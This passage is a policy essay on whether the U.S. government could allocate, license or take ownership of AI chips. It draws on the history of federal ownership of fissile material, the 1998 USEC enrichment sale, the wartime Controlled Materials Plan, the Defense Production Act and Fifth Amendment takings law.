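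Federal title also meant that the president decided how much fuel civilians could have. In February 1956 President Eisenhower made 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available, half for American users, chiefly power reactors, and half for friendly countries. The AEC valued the uranium at $1 billion, or $25,000 a kilogram, and planned to distribute it over several years. It expected the uranium to be enough to start up several million kilowatts of generating capacity. American plans then totaled less than 1.2 million kilowatts, so the allocation did not limit them. The AEC promised to recommend more when users needed it.

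Some officials already saw the arrangement as temporary. Minutes of a mid-1950s Atomic Energy Commission meeting record Commissioner Thomas Murray's hope that private industry could get most of its fuel commercially in about five years.

### The Private Ownership Act of 1964

In March 1963, the AEC asked Congress to end mandatory federal ownership. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings that summer and in June 1964, and AEC and industry representatives supported the bill. President Johnson signed it on August 26, 1964.

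The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act (U.S. Congress, 1964) deleted the finding that federal title was essential. It also repealed the clause that gave the government automatic title to all fissile material, and extinguished any title that rested "solely" on that clause. The government kept title to the uranium it had bought and enriched, including the fuel it was leasing to utilities. From then on, new plutonium from a private reactor no longer became federal property as it formed.

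Congress phased in the rest:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 26, 1964 | Private parties may own fissile material under license |
| January 1, 1969 | The AEC may enrich customers' own uranium for a fee |
| December 31, 1970 | The AEC stops offering new fuel leases to power reactors, and its duty to buy their plutonium ends |
| June 30, 1973 | The last fuel leases to power reactors end |

After the 1973 deadline, a utility had to buy its leased fuel or return it. Private ownership of power-reactor fuel had become compulsory, although universities and other research users could keep leasing. To reduce buyers' risk, Congress let the AEC agree to buy back unused fuel at no more than the AEC's own selling price.

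Almost three years after the Act, the General Accounting Office, or GAO (1967), observed that very little material had passed from the government to private owners. Cost probably explains much of this. The AEC estimated that owning fuel would add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, depending on how the utility financed the fuel. For the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which received its construction permit in December 1964, that would come to $0.7 million to $1.4 million a year if the plant ran 80 percent of the time. Utilities had little reason to buy while leasing was cheaper, and without a deadline the government might have kept leasing them fuel indefinitely.

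### The arguments over title

The AEC's main long-term argument was fiscal. It calculated that if leasing continued, the government might have $3 billion to $4 billion tied up in power-reactor fuel by 1980. Prices have risen about tenfold since then, so that would be $30 billion to $40 billion today. The four biggest builders of AI data centers together invest that much in less than three weeks, so the fiscal argument is much stronger against a federal program to buy and lease out chips.

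A fuel market would also help uranium miners. The AEC's commitments to buy their output ended in 1970, and utilities that owned their fuel could replace the AEC as customers. The AEC expected its new enrichment service and competition among private suppliers to offset the extra cost to utilities during the 1970s. It also hoped the service would help American companies sell reactors abroad.

Private title also made fuel easier to finance. Congress extended the law's provision on mortgages and other liens to cover nuclear material as well as nuclear plants, so a utility could pledge its fuel as collateral, which it could not have done with uranium that belonged to the AEC.

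Reactors had also begun to compete with coal. Jersey Central chose a nuclear plant for Oyster Creek on commercial grounds, without AEC aid. In May 1964 two coal industry groups and the United Mine Workers petitioned the AEC to declare ordinary reactors practical, a finding that would in effect have ended direct federal assistance for new ones. The petition did not decide the ownership question, but it shows why cheap federal fuel was becoming harder to defend. A government that leased chips to some AI companies would face similar complaints from their competitors.

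Truman had argued in 1946 that private ownership of fissile material was too dangerous, and Congress had repeated the point in 1954. In 1964 Congress replaced that claim with a commitment to control the material "whether owned by the Government or others". Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said that mandatory government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and that the government would keep the necessary control. He did not explain why government title had seemed essential ten years earlier. The industry's growth was a good reason to want private ownership, but it did not make the material less dangerous.

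The public also had a claim to a return, since taxpayers had paid for the enrichment plants. Congress required the AEC to set sale and enrichment prices that gave the government "reasonable compensation" and did not discriminate among domestic customers. The AEC could not charge foreign customers less than American ones. Congress also capped the guaranteed price of plutonium at its value as reactor fuel, which ended any obligation to pay utilities for its value in weapons.

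### Enrichment for a fee

Under fee-based enrichment, or toll enrichment, a utility bought natural uranium from a mining company, had it converted to gas, and paid the AEC to enrich it. The amount of natural uranium it needed follows from the fact that all the uranium-235 ends up in either the product or the waste. If the product contains 4 percent uranium-235 and the waste 0.3 percent, then each kilogram of product requires:

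(4 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 9 kilograms of natural uranium

The AEC could therefore supply the whole industry without owning the fuel, but Congress still restricted the market. To protect American miners, it told the AEC not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors as long as the domestic uranium industry needed protection. The AEC could easily enforce the ban because it owned all the enrichment plants.

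AI developers who rent chips already have a similar arrangement, since they pay for the processing and own the trained model. If the government ran a cluster on these terms, it could decide which jobs to accept while developers kept ownership of their models.

### Which powers needed title

The 1954 Act attached eight conditions to every license for fissile material. The first kept title with the United States, and it was the only one Congress deleted in 1964. License holders still could not transfer the material unlawfully, use it in an unauthorized plant, or obtain it on terms that would let them build a bomb. They still had to meet safety standards, protect the government from damage claims, and surrender the material if the government recaptured it in a war or national emergency.

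Congress also required a license from the AEC to own fissile material or receive title to it, so a company that bought uranium could not sell it to whomever it liked. The Act also gave the AEC the power to requisition or condemn fissile material inside the country, with just compensation, which it had not needed while it owned all such material.

| Power | How the government held it after 1964 | Did it need title to the material? |
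|---|---|---|
| Decide who may hold material | Licenses for possession and ownership | No |
| Prevent users from building weapons | License condition | No |
| Restrict transfers and exports | Licenses and agreements with other countries | No |
| Require records and inspect | Regulation | No |
| Take material back | Emergency recapture, or requisition with compensation | Only to avoid paying for it |
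| Charge rent | Leases of federal material | Yes |
| Receive plutonium from private reactors | Purchase | Yes, to get it automatically |
| Decide how much uranium to enrich | Ownership of the plants | No, but it needed the plants |

Most of what the government gave up was therefore financial. If chip licensing were equally broad, government title would mainly add the right to collect rent and to recall chips without paying for them.

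Control became stricter on paper as the government gave up title, but it is harder to say whether it was as good in practice. NUMEC's uranium went missing while the AEC still owned it. The AEC approved stricter accounting rules for private plants in 1967, after private ownership had become legal. Two years later it asked Congress for heavier penalties for diverting fissile material, according to the records of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

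Higinbotham (1969) warned in *Nuclear safeguards* that fissile material was becoming harder to protect as private industry expanded. A later GAO review found that the risk of theft or loss rose with the amount of material and the number of organizations holding it. But leasing the same uranium to the same number of plants would have created much the same risk. We can't separate the effect of ownership in these years from the effects of the rules and the industry, because all three changed together. The period does show that the AEC could tighten control without owning the material.

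### The sale of the enrichment business in 1998

Congress had let private companies own reactors in 1954 and fuel in 1964, but the government kept enrichment for another three decades. In the mid-1970s the Ford administration proposed cooperative arrangements with private firms that wanted to build new enrichment plants. Papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act* file set out private, government and joint ownership as the options. The existing plants were still a federal operation in 1990, when consultants from Smith Barney advised that a business freed from government restrictions could do better. Wald's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* recounts their argument that the plants' operators had no incentive to improve because their contracts reimbursed their costs.

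In 1993 the government moved its uranium enrichment business into a federal corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and in July 1998 it sold USEC to investors through a public share offering. At a later hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), Representative Richard Burr said that Congress had concluded by the early 1990s that the government "had no business controlling an enterprise" that sold only to private customers.

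Even then, the government kept the plants and leased them to USEC, which left the government responsible for cleaning them up, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *USEC sale to be share offering*. Investors bought the business without most of the costs of its past operations. Before the sale, GAO had estimated that the government's continuing obligations from the enrichment program could reach $17.8 billion or more.

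Within two years USEC was in trouble. According to statements at the House hearing, the two plants were running at 25 to 35 percent of capacity, credit agencies had downgraded the company's bonds to junk, and it had announced 850 layoffs. Its annual net income, about $360 million five years earlier, looked likely to fall to $35 million. Representative Bart Stupak complained that the excess capacity and falling prices had been well known before the sale. Representative Ted Strickland, whose district included the Portsmouth plant, accused insiders of enriching themselves and suggested the government take over the industry again.

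The most serious criticism concerned Russia. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted uranium from its weapons into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States, expecting to earn about $12 billion. USEC, the government's purchasing agent, had to pay above-market prices for fuel that competed with the output of its own plants. USEC threatened to withdraw and backed down only in December 1999, by which time Russian fuel supplied nearly half of its annual sales, according to Government Executive (2001). The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* accused Washington of putting domestic commercial interests ahead of an agreement that reduced the nuclear danger.

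The Clinton administration replied that it had only followed Congress's instructions. A follow-up to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1995) reported that the sale had raised about $1.9 billion, some $800 million more than expected. The auditors credited Congress, which had taken GAO's advice to put the Treasury secretary in charge of the price. The company was not an obvious failure at the time of the sale, when the credit agency Standard & Poor's called its debt "moderate" and expected its finances to stabilize, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *100 million shares of USEC stock sold*.

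Later events support the critics. Wald writes that USEC tried and failed to develop laser and centrifuge enrichment, closed its old plants, went bankrupt and emerged as a smaller company called Centrus. The government went on supporting the company, and Senator Markey's office objected that one project at Paducah would cost between $616 million and $1.02 billion when another supplier could have met the same need for about $388 million. Congress has since provided $2.72 billion to rebuild American enrichment and reduce dependence on Russia.

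Wald argues that the government should never have left enrichment to private investors, and notes that the two leading Western producers are Orano, a French state company, and Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium. But government ownership alone would not have solved the problem, because the US government had run the business for half a century without replacing gaseous diffusion, while European producers built centrifuges that used about 90 percent less electricity.

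These failures also differed from the ones Truman had feared in 1946. The critics at the House hearing worried about supply, jobs and the Russian agreement, not about anyone making a bomb from USEC's uranium. A license can stop a company from selling to the wrong customer, but it can't make an unprofitable plant worth running or give managers a reason to put diplomacy ahead of their shareholders. A government that wants AI data centers to do unprofitable public work would have to own some or pay a company under an enforceable contract.

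### Did licensing depend on earlier ownership?

A defender of the 1946 system could argue that licensing worked only because federal ownership came first. Until 1954, the AEC and contractors whose costs it reimbursed held nearly all the fissile material in the country. As GAO explained in 1967, this let the AEC impose its accounting system on every contractor. By the time private companies could hold fissile material under license, the AEC already had an inventory, accounting methods and people who knew how to use them.

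The AEC also remained the only domestic enricher, so it knew how much enriched uranium it had shipped to each private plant. A regulator starting in 1964 with dozens of private enrichers would have had a much harder job.

This argument is strong on the inventory but weaker on the inspectors. The AEC had a small staff, which Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, puts at about 6,700 in 1952, compared with 135,000 people working for its contractors. Its accounting methods did not automatically carry over to licensees either, since in 1955 it decided to rely on their business sense. In the 1954 Act, Congress created an Inspection Division to check on both contractors and licensees, so it did not treat inspection as something only an owner could do. The AEC then licensed private holders for nine years before it gave up its claim to own everything they held.

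The early monopoly therefore helped mainly by giving the AEC a nearly complete opening inventory and a single point of supply. A chip registry could use the few manufacturers as its point of supply, but an opening inventory would be harder to compile, because the regulator would have to work out who owns millions of chips from the records of the companies that bought and sold them.

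## Allocation without ownership: the Controlled Materials Plan

A government can also control a scarce good by deciding who may buy it. During the Second World War, U.S. officials decided how much steel, copper and aluminum each war program could have, while private companies continued to buy, sell and use the metal. From 1943, officials made these allocations mainly through the Controlled Materials Plan. The plan is probably the best American precedent for allocating AI chips without taking title to them, although historians disagree about how much it achieved.

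### Too many top priorities

Officials first tried priority ratings. A government agency rated each contract A, B or C, with ten numbered grades under each letter, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996) explains why the ratings soon lost their meaning. An official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed if one of them ran late. Prime contractors could rate their own subcontracts, and they chose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ratings on top. This became known as "priorities inflation".

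A rating ranks orders but does not limit how many there are. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate a month and has A-1 orders for 150. The mill must fill those orders before any others, but the rating doesn't determine which 50 tons of them to put off. If officials create a higher grade for the most urgent work, every agency has a reason to claim that grade too.

By early 1942 the military's orders were far beyond what the country could produce. The War Production Board, the civilian agency President Roosevelt set up that January, totaled the year's programs at about $60 billion and estimated that industry could make at most about $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10 percent, which still left a large gap, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history. In the summer and fall, dozens and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly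 for lack of materials, while some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months.

The Board's first replacement for priorities was the Production Requirements Plan. From October 1942, about 10,000 of the larger war contractors had to report their needs and inventories, and the Board decided how much material each plant could buy. This limited the total they could buy, and the reports exposed large excess inventories. But the Board had too few people to judge so many plants, and the Army and some large manufacturers attacked the system as unworkable.

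### How the Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who became a vice chairman of the Board in September 1942, wanted a system in which Washington made fewer decisions. He brought together, behind locked doors, the people who had devised several rival schemes and British advisers experienced in steel allocation. The Board announced the resulting compromise on November 2, 1942, began a trial in April 1943 and made the Plan compulsory in July. It covered only steel, copper and aluminum. Eberstadt expected that controlling these metals would largely settle how other resources were distributed, since a program that could not get steel would also stop competing for workers and machine tools.

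Suppose the Army wanted tanks. Its contractors drew up a bill of materials, which listed the metal needed for one tank, including normal scrap and spoilage, and how many months before delivery the metal had to arrive. The Army multiplied these amounts by the number of tanks it wanted, added the metal needed for its other programs, and sent the total to the Board.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) named seven "claimant agencies": the Army (through the War Department), the Navy, the Maritime Commission, a unit that scheduled aircraft production, two agencies that dealt with foreign countries, and an Office of Civilian Supply. The Board's staff estimated how much metal the mills would produce, and its Requirements Committee, on which every claimant had a seat, divided up the supply. Eberstadt chaired the committee and made the final decisions. An agency that received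 less than it had asked for was supposed to cut its programs to fit.

The Army then divided its allotment among its main contractors and gave each an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. The tank maker passed part of its allotment, with the number, to the company that made the turrets. That company did the same with its own suppliers, and so on until a company sent the number to a steel mill with an order. The mill filled the order and reported its shipments to the Board. Anyone who cheated could be fined up to $10,000, sentenced to a year in prison, or both.

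This chain worked for what the Board called Class A products, such as a turret that a supplier made for one known customer. It did not work for a manufacturer that sold standard parts in small quantities to hundreds of firms, because each customer would have had to send it a tiny allotment. The Board put these parts on a Class B list and allotted metal directly to their makers. A tank maker left the steel in Class B parts out of its own request so that nobody counted that steel twice.

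The Army's atomic bomb project got its steel, copper and aluminum through the same system. In 1942, before the Plan began, copper was so scarce that the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets of one uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

### Requests and supply in late 1943

Landon-Lane and Rockoff reprint the Board's figures for the fourth quarter of 1943, the second in which the Plan was compulsory.

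| Metal | Requested | Estimated supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million tons) | 19.60 | 15.38 | 16.70 | 15.89 |
| Alloy steel (million tons) | 2.94 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys (million pounds) | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminum (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

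The agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the mills could supply. Some of the excess was padding, since an agency that expected a cut had good reason to exaggerate. The office that allocated aluminum shapes to aircraft makers kept what one history calls a "double set of books" and took two quarters to bring its stated needs into line with its actual use.

The Board allotted about 85 percent of the carbon steel that the agencies had requested. That was still 9 percent more than the estimated supply, perhaps because the Board wanted to keep the mills under pressure. The agencies then handed out only 95 percent of what they had received, and companies apparently ordered less metal than their allotments allowed. Companies rarely leave allotments unused when they badly need the material, so this suggests that the metals were no longer very scarce.

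### How much the Plan achieved

Most historians have credited the Plan with the success of American war production. In the most influential account, published in 1951, the writer Eliot Janeway noted that munitions production rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and said the Plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Textbooks and official histories followed him, as did Rockoff in an earlier book.

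Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that annual figures don't show the order of events. On the Board's monthly index, munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the Plan became compulsory. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war output grew only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel the following March, and all three then fell because orders fell. Statistical tests showed that the growth of most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Between those dates, growth sped up only in ammunition, in February 1943, two months before the trial of the Plan began.

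They also argue that the Plan was a retreat from central planning. The previous system had covered many more materials and required the Board to judge each plant's needs. Under the Plan, the Board divided three metals among a few agencies and left the remaining decisions to them and their contractors. In their view, the surge in weapons production came mainly from companies hurrying to win profitable government work. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40 percent from 1939 to 1942. The aluminum producer Alcoa tripled its output between 1941 and 1943, after the government offered it plant contracts with good profits and little risk.

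The timing refutes Janeway's claim, because a system that started in April 1943 cannot explain a boom that was nearly over by July. The official history, *Full Tide of War*, supports this in one respect, since its account of a reorganization in February 1943 already refers to the "declining relative urgency of materials control". By then, shortages of valves, motors and bearings were often worse than shortages of materials. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still be unable to finish a ship for lack of parts, and the Board had to write separate rules for scheduling parts production.

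The evidence against a smaller effect is weaker. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested whether the Plan raised the growth rate of munitions production, using only the months up to each series' peak. For most kinds of munitions, the Plan was in force for just a few of those months. The estimated effect was positive for everything except aircraft, but never statistically significant. A test on so little data could easily miss a moderate benefit.

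The Plan might also have helped industry make more from the same metal. Output per ton of steel rose after July 1943, but it had been rising before then. Steel stocks in the Maritime Commission's shipyards fell to a low in August 1943, perhaps because the yards were hoarding less, and then rose again. Labor productivity in those yards rose about 12 percent from the start of the compulsory Plan to a peak a few months later. Much of that gain probably came from practice, since the yards were building the same ships repeatedly.

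The argument from unused allotments is also stronger for some metals than for others. Agencies gave contractors allotments for only 88 percent of the aluminum supply, so the aluminum shortage was clearly over. For carbon steel the figure was 103 percent, so contractors held allotments for more steel than the mills could deliver. More allotments went unused further down the chain, but no figures exist for how many.

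Total output is not the best measure of a rationing system. The Board's planners complained in October 1942 that factories were ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on the hard ones needed alongside them. If the Plan moved steel to landing craft from trucks that nobody needed yet, it helped the war effort without adding much to the index. The historian Alan Milward thought there would have been too little steel for landing craft without the Plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff examine ships, guns and aircraft separately, but their index for ships does not distinguish landing craft from other vessels.

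Part of the credit may belong to a cruder step, the cuts in production goals that the Board forced on the military in the fall of 1942, months before the Plan took effect. *Full Tide of War* calls any system of control futile without such cuts. This suggests that in a chip shortage, persuading the largest users to ask for less may matter more than how officials design the tickets.

### What the Defense Production Act allows today

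The government revived the method during the Korean War. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, and the Truman administration used it to set up a new Controlled Materials Plan for the same three metals in 1951. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three of the Act's original seven titles remain.

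Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other work. It covers services as well as materials, so a federal agency could use it to get computing time from a cloud company or chips from Nvidia. Title I also covers allocation, but the government now uses it mostly to put priority ratings on contracts, the method that broke down in 1942. Ratings can work when the government needs only a small share of an industry's output. If the government began rating a large share of chip orders, it would probably cause priorities inflation again.

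To divide chips among civilian users, the president would have to make two findings, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes from the law: that chips are "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The first finding would be fairly easy to defend, but the second would be harder because the Defense Department could probably get the chips it needs by putting priority ratings on its own orders. A president who mainly wanted more chips for hospitals or universities would have to explain how that related to defense.

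Title III lets the government make loans, purchases and purchase commitments to expand supply, much as the AEC did for uranium. Title VII lets it demand information from companies. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 when he ordered developers to report on large training runs and clusters. A chip plan would need this power to find out which chips companies already had.

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes using Titles I and III together to buy chips for a federal cloud. The cloud would serve government users first and could later open to researchers and the public. Dodge argues that AI chips qualify as an industrial resource needed for defense, and that Congress brought computing within the Act in 2003 when it added "cyber-based" systems to the definition of critical infrastructure. Under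 Title III, the president would normally have to find that industry would not supply enough chips without federal action, and that buying them was the most cost-effective and practical solution. Congress would also have to approve purchases above $50 million. Presidents often waive these requirements, which they can do in a national emergency or by finding that a shortage would severely impair the country's defense.

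The legal argument is plausible, but the sums are small. The Act's fund can carry over no more than $750 million from earlier years. Dodge gives a price of up to $30,000 for an Nvidia H100. At $30,000 each, $750 million would buy 25,000 chips, but not the servers, buildings or electricity needed to run them. That is 25 times as many chips as the university had in the earlier example, and enough for researchers to complete a frontier training run in about four months. But $750 million is less than Nvidia's data-center business now earns in a day. Congress can appropriate more in any year, and the Defense Department has asked for about $30 billion under the Act for fiscal 2027. The main purposes of that request include missiles, minerals and chemicals.

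Dodge acknowledges that federal orders could displace other important users while chips were scarce. Grabow (2026) objects more broadly in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have kept stretching the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. Dodge justifies a public cloud partly by AI's usefulness in siting wind farms, which would give Grabow another example.

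The Act is also temporary. Most of it lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025. Congress later moved the next expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that took effect in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and could narrow Title I. A draft of that bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have stopped the president from controlling the general civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

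### Dividing a quarter's supply of chips

Suppose American buyers can get 1 million AI chips in one quarter, and supply can't rise quickly because new chip factories take years to build. Five groups of users ask for 1.4 million in total. (All quantities are hypothetical.) The table shows what each group would get if officials cut every request by the same percentage, and what each might get if a committee reviewed the requests.

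| Group | Request | Equal cut | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 150,000 | 107,000 | 130,000 |
| Science | 100,000 | 71,000 | 90,000 |
| Health | 100,000 | 71,000 | 80,000 |
| Frontier developers | 600,000 | 429,000 | 400,000 |
| Other firms | 450,000 | 321,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 1,400,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

An equal cut is simple, but it rewards groups that inflate their requests. If the frontier developers doubled their request to 1.2 million, the total would be 2 million and everyone would get half. The developers would then receive the 600,000 chips they wanted, and defense would drop to 75,000. The committee therefore has to judge how many chips each group needs.

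After the committee decides, the process could closely follow the wartime one. The Department of Health and Human Services would divide its 80,000 chips among hospitals and research institutes. A hospital would send its allotment number to a server maker, which would pass it to Nvidia with an order. Nvidia would take the place of the steel mill, filling orders that came with a valid number and reporting what it shipped.

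This part of the analogy holds well. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, so the government would have fewer suppliers to supervise than it had with steel, copper and aluminum. Those companies have to reserve factory capacity in advance and can forecast their output. As long as orders exceed supply, somebody has to decide which customers wait, and at present the chip companies largely make that decision.

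The government would not have to buy the chips or compensate their owners, but it would probably have to control prices. If Nvidia could charge whatever it liked, a hospital might be unable to afford its allotment. If officials fixed the price at $30,000 a chip when other buyers would pay $40,000, the frontier developers' allotment alone would be worth $4 billion more than they paid for it. Every group would lobby for a larger share, and some holders would be tempted to resell. The maximum penalty for breaking a Title I order is still a $10,000 fine, a third of the fixed price of one chip, and a year in prison.

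The committee would also find it hard to check the requests. In 1943 an engineer could work out from the drawings how much steel a tank required, and once the Army had enough tanks, it didn't need steel for more. AI research has no bill of materials, and a developer can nearly always use more chips to run more experiments or train a larger model, so its request has no obvious upper limit.

Because chips last for years, the committee would control much less than it seemed to. Steel from a mill soon became part of a ship or a tank, and the next quarter's ships needed new steel. If chip sales double every year, one quarter's output is only about a sixth of all the chips sold so far. In this example, buyers would already have about 5.3 million chips when the quarter began. If frontier developers were using 2 million of them, the committee's decision would leave them with 2.4 million, only 8 percent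 fewer than the 2.6 million they wanted. After a year, the controls would cover about half of all chips, but the limit in the House draft would normally have ended them at that point.

Renting causes a different problem by making allotments harder to trace. A hospital that buys its own server resembles a Class A manufacturer, because officials can follow the allotment to a known user. A cloud company is more like a maker of Class B parts, since it sells the same computing to thousands of customers. The Board used Class B for goods that did not fit its main system, but most chips would fall into that category because so many users rent. Officials could allot a cloud company 300,000 chips for ordinary businesses, but they would have to rely on the company's billing records to know whether ordinary businesses were using them.

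Even chips that reached the right owner could be used for other work. Suppose the health group uses its 80,000 chips 60 percent of the time and rents them out for the rest. Over three months, the rented time comes to about 70 million chip-hours, just enough for a frontier training run. By contrast, a bus company could not lend the steel in its buses to a tank factory every night. The committee could forbid such rentals, but then expensive chips would sit idle during a shortage. It could also allot hours of computing for particular purposes, but it would have to check what people were running.

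## Why chips already in private use are harder to take

An allocation committee can decide who gets new chips, but the chips already in use stay with their owners. To control those as fully as the AEC controlled plutonium, the government would have to take them from the companies that bought them. In 1946, hardly anyone outside the government owned fissile material, no civilian business depended on it, and the government had made nearly all of it, so taking title cost little and disrupted nobody. If the opposite is true of AI chips on all three points, a similar law would be very expensive and disruptive today.

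### How far the contrast holds

This account of 1946 is accurate except on patents. Manufacturers had used uranium to color glass and pottery before the war, but that was natural uranium, which Congress mostly left in private hands. But Congress did revoke private patents on inventions that were useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and promised to compensate the owners. Patent claims against the nuclear program could take years to settle. Enrico Fermi and his former colleagues in Rome, who had patented a method that used slow neutrons, settled with the government only in 1953, for $300,000.

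Private companies own most AI chips, though this is fairly recent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes how supercomputers for AI changed from scientific tools into industrial ones, while the share owned by governments and universities shrank.

A civilian market also exists, and it is growing very fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the compute that frontier labs don't use probably runs smaller developers' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

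The government did not make the chips either, though federal research money helped create the semiconductor industry. Federal laboratories own some AI hardware. El Capitan, a supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs on more than 40,000 AMD MI300A chips, but those are about 0.2 percent of the AI chips that companies had sold by late 2025.

### How many chips there are, and where

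Sales estimates from Epoch AI add up to about 20.7 million AI chips between the start of 2022 and roughly October 2025. The chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is misleading, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, made up 12 percent of the chips but 35 percent of the computing power.

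By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI expected the total to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would put it at 40 to 60 million now, with 50 million a reasonable central estimate. Perhaps 40 million of those are running, since new chips take a few months to install.

Data on individual sites lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts. Four of the largest average about 1,080 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that rate all 96 might hold 16 million. In September 2026, the 86 sites then on the list held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that share still applies, about 37 million H100-equivalents are in operation worldwide. This figure is probably a little high, because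 smaller sites tend to have older and less efficient chips.

The five largest American owners held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). US companies together control about 80 percent, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in August 2026, citing Epoch AI.

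About a quarter of the compute is outside the United States, though this figure is uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes 75 percent of the performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China, while Epoch AI's sales data give Chinese companies only about 5 percent at the end of 2025. The sales data leave out smuggled chips, and the supercomputer dataset omits some machines, so the US share could also be off by several points.

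American companies own some of the chips abroad. Oracle has a site in Batam, Indonesia, with about 84,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Congress could order Oracle to sign over these chips, but US marshals could not go to Indonesia to collect them. Elsewhere, American companies are only customers. OpenAI, for example, is due to use a cluster in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to G42, an Emirati company, and could hold 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. President Trump has been considering a ban on US companies building AI data centers abroad, according to *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026). A ban would slow the spread of chips abroad but would not bring back those already there.

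Although these totals exclude gaming hardware, a seizure law that copied the export rules' performance limit of 4,800 would also apply to the RTX 4090 gaming cards in people's homes. Congress could exempt consumer cards, but some small companies and university groups use them for AI work, and the exemption would give more buyers a reason to do the same.

### What counts as a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The rule applies to movable goods as well as land. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), raisin growers challenged a program that required them to give part of their crop to the government in some years to keep prices up. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. A law that gave the government title to a company's chips would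 almost certainly be a taking too, even if the company kept possession of them.

The Court added that the government could have limited the growers' sales without automatically owing them anything. When the government only regulates property, courts usually weigh how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations about the investment, and what kind of action the government took, and owners seldom win. For four years, export controls have reduced what Nvidia can earn from its chips, and the government has not had to pay for the lost sales.

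Two cases from the Second World War show the difference between closing a business and taking it over. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to more useful work. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken over the mines. In 1943 the government did take possession of the coal mines, to end a strike. It left the companies' managers in charge, but it still had to compensate one of the owners, Pewee Coal, for operating losses. By this logic, ordering a company to switch off a cluster could cost the government less than ordering it to hand the cluster over, although the owner might be worse off.

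A ban on private possession falls in between. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's ban on rapid-fire gun attachments, even though it gave owners no compensation, partly because they did not have to give the attachments to the state. Congress could try a similar ban on private clusters above a certain size and let owners sell their surplus chips to smaller users. But if the federal government were the only permitted buyer, a court would probably see the ban as a seizure.

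Licensing and inspection are legally safer. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Court ruled that California had taken property by making farms admit union organizers, but it distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections. A rule that made cloud companies give universities a tenth of their computing time for free would be much riskier, because it is more like the raisin program.

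When the government takes property, it owes the owner the market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. The original price doesn't determine that value, and the owner normally can't claim lost profits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949, in a case about a requisitioned tugboat, that the government also doesn't have to pay for a price increase caused by its own demand. That rule would not reduce the payment for chips much, because private buyers have caused most of the shortage.

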